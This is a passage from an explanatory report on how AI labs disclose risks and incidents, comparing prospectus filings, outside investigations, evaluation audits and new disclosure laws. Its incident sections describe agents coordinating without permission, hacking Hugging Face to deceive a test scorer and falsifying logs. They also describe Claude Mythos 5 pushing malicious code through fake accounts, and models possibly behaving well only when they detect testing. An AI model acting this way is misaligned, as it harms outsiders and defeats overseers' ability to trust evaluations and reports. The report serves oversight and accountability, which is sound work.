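Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects instead that the S-1 mentions catastrophes, job losses and rogue agents only as risks to Anthropic. He and Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the harm. When he compared the S-1 with this register, he found that Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned the loss of skills that can follow. He wants the company to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else.

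One objection is that a prospectus is written for investors, and listing every harm to society would make it even longer and harder to use. Some of Chakravorti's examples also have little to do with Anthropic, such as the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic material for OpenAI and a fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, another of the company's founders, promises "an honest accounting" every year. Her examples are all good news, such as people finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws with Claude's help. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort more than results.

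The reply therefore answers only part of his criticism. The risk reports are written for the public, but they cover only catastrophes. In February, Anthropic wrote that it considered other risks important too, and referred readers to its usage policy and research. If a doctor's skills faded because she relied on Claude, that harm would fall outside the risk reports, and it would appear in the S-1 only if it might cost the company money. Anthropic may study such harms elsewhere, but it does not have to account for them in either kind of document.

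### A similar comparison for Alphabet

Alphabet also describes AI risks to investors in its filings and to the public in Google DeepMind's safety reports. For example, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro discussed the danger that a model could help somebody build a chemical or biological weapon, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no mention of such capabilities in the Alphabet annual report they read.

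The comparison is only approximate because it uses an annual report older than Gemini 3 Pro. It is unclear whether Alphabet's latest Form 10-K mentions weapons. Alphabet has warned investors that its AI work could lead to "harmful content". That phrase is broad enough to include instructions for a weapon, but few investors would think of that when they read it.

Anthropic was much more direct, telling investors that its most capable models had already shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. So Alphabet also seems to have a gap between what it tells the public and what it tells investors, and on this risk its gap is wider than Anthropic's.

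This does not necessarily make Anthropic the more honest company. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and could probably survive a scandal over one model. Anthropic sells little besides its models, so the same danger is more likely to be material to its shareholders. A prospectus from OpenAI, which depends on its models almost as heavily, would be a closer comparison.

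## What outside investigators found and what labs left out

Comparing two documents by the same company can expose contradictions between them, but outsiders need their own evidence to find facts the company left out of both. For each of two incidents in July 2026, a lab and an outside investigator both published accounts, which can be compared. In the first incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

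| | Break-in at Hugging Face | Attack on a software project |
|---|---|---|
| First to disclose it | Hugging Face, July 16 | AISI, August 4 |
| The lab's main account | OpenAI, August 26 | Anthropic, October 23 |
| The outsider's main account | METR and Redwood Research, August 26 | AISI, October 23 |
| What both say | Models taking a hacking test coordinated without permission, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Mythos 5 went beyond its task, acted against real people and was the most aggressive model tested |
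| What the outsider added | The number of agents, and evidence that they mainly wanted to fool the test's scorer | A less flattering explanation for the better behaviour of newer models |
| The outsider's access | Records that OpenAI supplied | Its own records, since it ran the test |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI gave thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was a copy of a model and was supposed to work in isolation, but the agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a small part to GPT-5.6 Sol, as does METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Both also say that impossible tasks encouraged the agents to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been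 solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the attack as much larger than people had previously believed. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group.

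OpenAI and METR give different accounts of why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and most news stories gave the same explanation. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce a valid answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

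This difference matters for prevention because a lab can stop models from stealing answers by storing the answers somewhere safe, but that would not have removed these agents' reason to attack. OpenAI did not hide the behaviour, since it reported that agents tried to deceive the scorer, but it gave this less emphasis in its account.

The accounts also seem to conflict over tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent had falsified the record of what a command did. All were small, obvious tests. OpenAI may have meant different logs, but METR thought a grader would have used transcripts like the ones it examined. METR did not see OpenAI's report until it was published, so it could not raise the conflict beforehand.

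OpenAI told the public more about the weeks before the attack than the outside investigator did. According to OpenAI, agents first used the software store as a message board during training in May, and an internal team noticed this around May 26. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on that decision. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, the day before the events that led to the break-in began.

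These are probably the most embarrassing facts in either report. METR could not check most of them, because almost all of its data came from July 7 or later. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions. OpenAI had added one of them, about whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

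Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They could not query the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR said that, except where noted, the removed material was not important to its conclusions.

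METR acknowledged that it had reasons to be gentle, since it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these considerations had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its findings.

The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. In one case, Sol summarised an agent's malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule it out.

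Both reports leave gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR partly filled this gap by reporting that OpenAI instructed the agents to use only one specified weakness. A more important open question is why the internal team's observations in May had not alerted the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. OpenAI wrote that in early July these leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board. California's lawsuit may eventually make the internal messages public.

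### The attack on a software project

UK AISI discovered the second incident itself. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and a week later AISI published its *Incident Report*. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards, as was standard in its tests at the time.

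In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside its task that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

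eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* gives totals for all the models in the test: 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. If those 122 include the 43 runs of Mythos 5, other models misbehaved in only one run out of 79.

AISI had a stake in the findings because it had designed the test and failed to contain it. Blaming the model would make AISI look better, and blaming the set-up would do the same for Anthropic. Neither pushed the explanation that favoured it very far. AISI said it had done extensive work on its own security, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model's behaviour had contributed and called it "a severe form of dishonesty".

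Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks.

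If Mythos 5's belief that nobody was real had driven its behaviour, correcting the belief should have helped. It didn't, so the belief is a poor excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks it is in a simulation. They also found similar but less pronounced problems in other companies' models, a finding that is more persuasive from AISI than it would be from Anthropic.

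The main disagreement is about why newer models behaved better. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models improved because of better training or because they realised they were being evaluated. AISI found that the newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested.

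The 30% figure alone can't show whether Mythos 5.1 is safer than Mythos 5 or only behaves well when it recognises a simulation. Suppose it recognised the simulation in five out of every eight runs and behaved well in all of those, but attacked in 80% of the others, as Mythos 5 did. Its overall rate would be 3/8 × 80%, or 30%, but it would be just as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever it thought the situation was real. Researchers could look only at runs in which the model voices no suspicion, but a model might notice a test without mentioning it.

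eWeek reported that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident and kept its next model out of AISI's pre-release testing. Pausing tests that have just harmed outsiders, or nearly did, is reasonable. But these decisions also meant that AISI, which had exposed the problem, could not check before the release whether Anthropic had fixed it.

### Checks on evaluation reports

Few publications get investigations like these. Outsiders more often read a lab's argument closely, repeat one of its tests, or list what the lab left out.

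METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report was particularly thorough, because METR also saw the passages Anthropic had cut. But a reviewer who works from a lab's text is unlikely to find problems the lab has missed. When METR published its review in October 2025, Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off on its contractor platforms for about five months, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed. The pilot report was about sabotage, so METR had no reason to check the filters.

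In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks labs' safety practices at the website AI Lab Watch, criticised the reasoning in system cards. To conclude from a test that a model is safe, a lab needs a result, a threshold for danger, and a reason to trust that threshold. He found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually published the result, which often looked alarming, without explaining why it implied safety. For instance, OpenAI did not say which results on its biological tests would have changed its conclusion. He also thought the labs' testing methods underestimated the models' abilities.

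A lab may have good reasons to keep some thresholds private, since they could help an attacker. Anthropic also answered part of the criticism in its later risk reports, which list numbered claims supporting each rating. But METR complained that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, which is much the same as Stein-Perlman's criticism.

The labs do better on plain test scores. Epoch AI, a research group, ran recent models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found that most of the scores developers reported matched its own. This is to be expected, because anyone can repeat a public test, so a false score would be easy to expose.

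Outside results are less certain to match a lab's own when the lab can choose the test conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. When Epoch tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The released model was different, OpenAI had probably let the earlier one use more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so OpenAI had not necessarily misreported anything. But a customer who remembered the first figure would have overestimated the released model.

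Developers can also run many tests and publicise the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good but chance moved their scores by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average, even though every score was genuine. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a Meta competitor, and the website's operators disputed parts of the study.

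Other researchers have looked for topics that the labs' reports leave out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. The fall partly reflects new companies and changed criteria. Companies disclosed especially little about training data, computing power, and what happened once people were using the models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

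A high score on this index also does not show that a company's statements are true. By contrast, the developers' figures were mostly accurate in the comparison of GPQA Diamond scores, but that comparison gives no information about the tests they chose not to report.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared 186 reports that developers released with their models with 183 later evaluations, mostly by outsiders. The developers reported little about social impacts, and their reporting on bias and environmental effects had declined. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures often got low priority unless they helped sell the product or were legally required. This suggests that many omissions come from indifference rather than a decision to hide something.

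### Why agreement says little about completeness

If a lab and an outsider report the same fact, it is more likely to be true, especially if they learned it separately. Hugging Face and OpenAI each found the same stolen credentials in their own records, which is how they realised they were investigating the same attack. But outsiders usually see only what a lab lets them see. An investigator who receives a hundred transcripts can confirm everything the lab wrote about them without knowing about any transcripts the lab withheld.

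METR was able to partly check whether OpenAI had held back transcripts. OpenAI had given it both the messages on the board and the transcripts of the agents. METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of many important agents, METR would have found messages that didn't match any transcript.

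The method can only reveal gaps within the period and message board METR studied. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so METR could not have detected a message board missing from both. METR found signs that agents had also communicated elsewhere, but thought this accounted for little of the activity.

Anthropic had missed the fourth of Claude's break-ins in July, and found it while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore exposed an incident before METR had read anything. Anthropic's wider search later found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

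That is only moderately reassuring. If the last search could detect only half of all such incidents, it would still have had a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of finding all three incidents reported in July again. Anthropic also knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search, which made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

METR has more freedom under its agreement with Anthropic than it had at OpenAI. The investigation of the four incidents was initially set to last eight weeks. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the incident period and to let employees share confidential information. This access lets investigators ask employees what the lab has not shown them.

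### Research that labs delayed, blocked or softened

Employees are also the main source of evidence about unpublished research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers. Seven current and former scientists described the changes, which included a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One current employee said the company had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

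According to the same article, Google DeepMind also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming to retaliate against OpenAI, which suggests that it doesn't block only papers that embarrass it. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said that it routinely published them. Its 2025 paper on attacks against Gemini partly supports this, since it reported that many of the company's own defences had failed.

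Softening is harder to prove than blocking, because an outsider needs both the draft and the published version. Reuters had both for a paper on content recommendation systems, which it covered in December 2020 in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*. In the draft, the authors warned that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. After a manager asked for a more positive tone, they wrote instead that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness. This is unusually good evidence, but it concerns only one paper from six years ago.

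WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (2025) reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between analyzing rigorously and acting as the company's advocate. Other sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs.

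Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it was responsible for bringing the technology into the world. OpenAI also said that it had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research. It could have done all of this and still dropped unwelcome papers, but the departures do not prove that it did, since nobody has published a list of the papers it turned down.

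The most recent case involves contact with outside investigators. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

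The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the rules and the messages. Both sides could be partly right, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an investigator something the investigator ought to know. Either way, the dismissals could make outside reviews less informative. METR learned a good deal from talking with OpenAI's staff in August, and people who fear for their jobs will probably speak more carefully.

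### Which topics company researchers neglect

A lab can also avoid unwelcome findings by never starting the research. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers in three areas where they thought the companies also had little incentive to do more. These included multi-agent safety, which concerns the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, and the study of models that researchers make misaligned on purpose.

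Their prediction was wrong for the second area, because Anthropic has since published several such studies. Their concern about multi-agent safety now looks justified. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents jointly attacked Hugging Face. More published research might not have prevented the attack, but might have helped OpenAI's staff recognise the danger of the message board sooner.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, selected from 9,439 papers on generative AI by five large AI companies and six US universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing. They gave less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, including medical and financial errors, misinformation, and features that make a product addictive.

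Counting papers cannot show why a topic is missing. A company might study addictive features internally and keep the results private, or its researchers might find alignment more interesting. But outside researchers cannot easily fill this gap. A university can test a released model for bias without the developer's help, but it needs the company's records to find out how many users rely too heavily on a chatbot. Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to give outside researchers more access to data on how people use their models.

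## What makes company disclosure more informative

Giving outside researchers more data is one of many proposals for making labs' disclosures more informative. Nobody has tested most of these proposals on AI labs, so the best evidence comes from similar reforms elsewhere. Researchers have measured the effects of two of them fairly well. One made mine owners include their safety records in financial reports, and the other published the error rates of named face analysis products.

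### Safety records in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made SEC-registered mine owners tell investors about safety. Under the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), they list certain violations, legal actions and deaths in their regular reports. When the government's mine safety agency sends them certain orders, such as one about an imminent danger, they must also file a Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important news between regular reports.

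The agency already published these safety records on its website, so the law revealed almost nothing new. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could therefore isolate the effect of putting known facts where investors would see them, by comparing mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the law reduced injuries by 13% and safety citations by about 11%. For example, if injuries at the comparison mines fell from 100 to 90 a year, injuries at similar mines covered by the law would fall from 100 to about 78.

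Mine owners report injuries themselves, so some of that drop could come from underreporting. But government inspectors issue the citations, and those fell too. The improvement came with a 0.9% drop in productivity relative to mines the law didn't cover.

Investors seem to have provided the pressure. When a safety problem appeared on the company's Form 8-K as well as on the agency's website, the median share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when it appeared only on the website. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much after an imminent danger order. The filings probably mattered because few investors checked the agency's mine safety database, even though it was public.

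Law professor Karen Woody objects in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that using securities law for social purposes stretches the idea of materiality too far. She also points out that the law covers only SEC-registered companies, of which the study examined 151, and does not make miners at other companies any safer.

Both objections apply to AI, and the second is more serious for AI because most frontier labs have been private. Mining also has a fairly clear measure of harm, and inspectors who collect the facts and whom a mine owner can't send away to reduce its citations. An AI lab can reduce its reported faults by testing less. The study is therefore good evidence for publishing standard figures that somebody else has checked, but much weaker evidence for asking labs to describe their faults in their own words.

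### Naming companies in an outside audit

In 2018 the *Gender Shades* audit found that software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii all misjudged gender from photographs far more often for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The auditors sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names two months later.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

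| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

The three named companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and the other two took about 190 days.

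This does not prove that the publicity caused the improvement. The first audit covered only three companies, and Amazon and Kairos might have been improving just as quickly, since nobody had measured their earlier gaps. The named companies could also have tuned their software to the test's photographs. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, so it probably had at least some influence.

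IBM also published its own error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5%, while the outside test found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers the software gave with more than 99% confidence. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who saw only IBM's figure would have badly misjudged the product.

The audit was a favourable case for disclosure because anyone could buy access to the software and repeat the test, and everyone agreed on what counted as a mistake. Rivals appeared in the same table, so each had reason to fix the fault before the others did. Some faults in frontier models are similar, such as a chatbot's tendency to invent facts. Others are much harder to audit because the model detects that it is being tested, or because only the lab can use the model. The evidence also concerns faults that outsiders found, so it supports independent testing more directly than it supports self-criticism.

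### Protecting people who admit mistakes

Disclosure could also become more informative if people had less to fear from it. The best-known scheme is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has let US pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes in confidence since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise people for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes.

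Pilots can trust NASA more easily because it does not regulate airlines. But reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how often it happens. It is also hard to tell how much the scheme has improved safety, because flying was becoming safer for many other reasons.

Hospitals have a different kind of protection under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. They can send analyses of medical errors to specialised patient safety organisations, and people who sue the hospital generally cannot obtain those analyses. The patient's medical records stay available, so a family can find out what happened but may never learn why the hospital thinks it happened. Hospitals that use these organisations mostly find them helpful, but a fall in injuries would be much stronger evidence that they improve safety.

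Some US courts have gone further and recognised a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which lets an organisation keep candid internal reviews out of a lawsuit. In an influential 1970 case, a federal court in Washington, DC, refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of meetings about a patient's death, reasoning that doctors would not speak frankly if their words could be used in a malpractice suit. Many other courts have rejected or narrowed the privilege. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit declined to protect a cruise company's routine safety reviews, because companies have many reasons to conduct them even without the privilege.

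Most leading US labs are based in the Ninth Circuit, so they could not rely on the self-critical analysis privilege. It would not cover a published risk report anyway, since it only protects documents that an organisation has kept confidential. A broader privilege might even encourage labs to keep more of their reviews secret.

Suppose a lab has ten near misses a year and publishes three of them. If it could report confidentially to a government agency, the agency might learn of nine, but the lab might stop publishing any. Customers, other labs and researchers would then know less, and would find it harder to tell whether the agency was doing its job.

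The case for protection also depends on who receives it. Engineers who fear for their jobs may keep quiet about a failed monitoring tool, so protecting those who report one is easy to justify. It is harder to justify protecting the lab itself from claims by outsiders its models have harmed.

Aviation also offers a compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its conclusions, but US law bars people from using the board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, though they can still use the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could give the public an independent analysis of an incident that plaintiffs couldn't use as evidence. That would deprive people with good claims of useful evidence, and nobody has measured whether it would make labs more candid.

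### The rules that labs now face

By December 2026 California and the European Union had disclosure rules for frontier labs in force, and New York's were about to start.

| | Status in early December 2026 | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use |
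| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety frameworks and model reports | Serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Available to sign since 2025 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, in some cases | Full frameworks and model reports, and serious incidents |

SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they have found from internal use of models that outsiders cannot test. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

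The law also gives labs a little more reason to be accurate. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without exposing the information being protected.

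Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that most of the categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

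Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California's government, the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify under SB 53. The law therefore did not require OpenAI to disclose its models' role in the attack, the largest known incident of this kind, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a request to cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it is less clear that it would cover a model that creates fake accounts to deceive a software maintainer, as Claude Mythos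 5 did.

No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December. California has relied on other powers against OpenAI. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state's attorney general opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. The lawsuit that followed in November mainly concerns unfair business practices and public nuisance.

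Outsiders don't yet know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53 because the reports are confidential. The state must start issuing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, when several of its duties begin, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These summaries could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but without names they would put little pressure on any one lab.

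New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says these reports are also exempt from public-records law. The state opened registration for large developers in November, and its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a large developer, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue. Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027.

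The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, companies send the European Commission's AI Office detailed reports on their most capable models. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce a serious risk. The AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models, and no such fine appears to have been announced.

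All three regimes therefore keep incident reports from the public. In mining, the benefit seems to have come from investors seeing the records, so confidential reports may not put the same pressure on labs, though they may still help officials respond. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This could keep one state from missing a pattern that another has noticed, but the public still would not see the reports.

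Supporters of these laws mostly regard them as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and governments check it. The report concludes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers now works for Anthropic, and one of its advisers for OpenAI.

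Outside checking is the least developed part of company disclosure. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor left the audits out, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

### Three proposals for fuller disclosure

Allmendinger and colleagues cite a proposal by Strauss and colleagues (2025) that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K. Companies usually have four business days to file one, and since 2023 they have had to report material cyberattacks this way. The mining study supports the idea, since the reform it examined included prompt reports of dangerous conditions.

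The main difficulty is deciding which incidents to include. If companies reported only incidents that were material to investors, a firm as large as Alphabet could leave out nearly all of them. If they reported every incident, readers would have to search through thousands of trivial errors. Early reports can also be incomplete. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed its intrusion before it knew who was responsible. A narrower rule could cover cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outsider's systems or injured someone, whatever the cost to the company. It would still not cover labs that do not file reports with the SEC.

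The SEC is unlikely to adopt such a rule soon. In December 2025, its chairman, Atkins, said he preferred relying on the existing test of materiality over writing special disclosure rules for AI. Experience partly supports him, since guidance on cybersecurity seems to have encouraged companies to warn of risks regardless of their exposure. But that guidance led to more warnings about possible events, and Strauss and colleagues want companies to report what has already happened. Relying on materiality also leaves out serious harm to other people when that harm costs the company little.

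A double materiality rule requires companies to disclose harms to other people as well as risks to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues favour this rule because company filings almost never mention harms such as mass disinformation or damage to the news media.

Woody's objection also applies here, because securities law exists to protect investors and this would use it for a different purpose. A more practical problem is that the company would decide which harms were important enough to report. The EU already requires some large companies to report on this basis. According to research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, companies more often consider harm to their workers or customers important enough to report than harm to the communities they affect. The EU has also reduced the number of companies that must report, largely because of the cost. None of its ten reporting topics is specifically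 about AI.

Allmendinger and colleagues also suggest getting around the problem by having public authorities make the harms expensive for companies. For example, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Under the ordinary test, a company facing a fine of that size would have to tell investors about the risk. This works only if a law covers the harm and a regulator is willing to enforce it.

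Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, describing the harm its products could do to everyone else. He argues that Anthropic has a particular duty to do this because it is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. The statement would cover what has worked when people supervise AI, who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have enough time, records and authority to overrule it.

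These would be useful facts, but Anthropic does not have many of them. A hospital that uses Claude knows how long its doctors spend checking the answers, but Anthropic usually does not. The company would also be assessing itself, so the statement could easily become another list of good works. The statement would be more convincing if Anthropic had to respond to harms recorded by outsiders, such as those in Chakravorti's register, and publish figures where it had them.

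### A template for a specific warning

A lab could make its warnings more informative without waiting for any of these reforms. The following warning is invented, but many companies publish something similar:

> Our AI agents may sometimes take actions that users do not intend, which could lead to loss of data. We take safety seriously and continue to improve our safeguards.

A more informative version might read:

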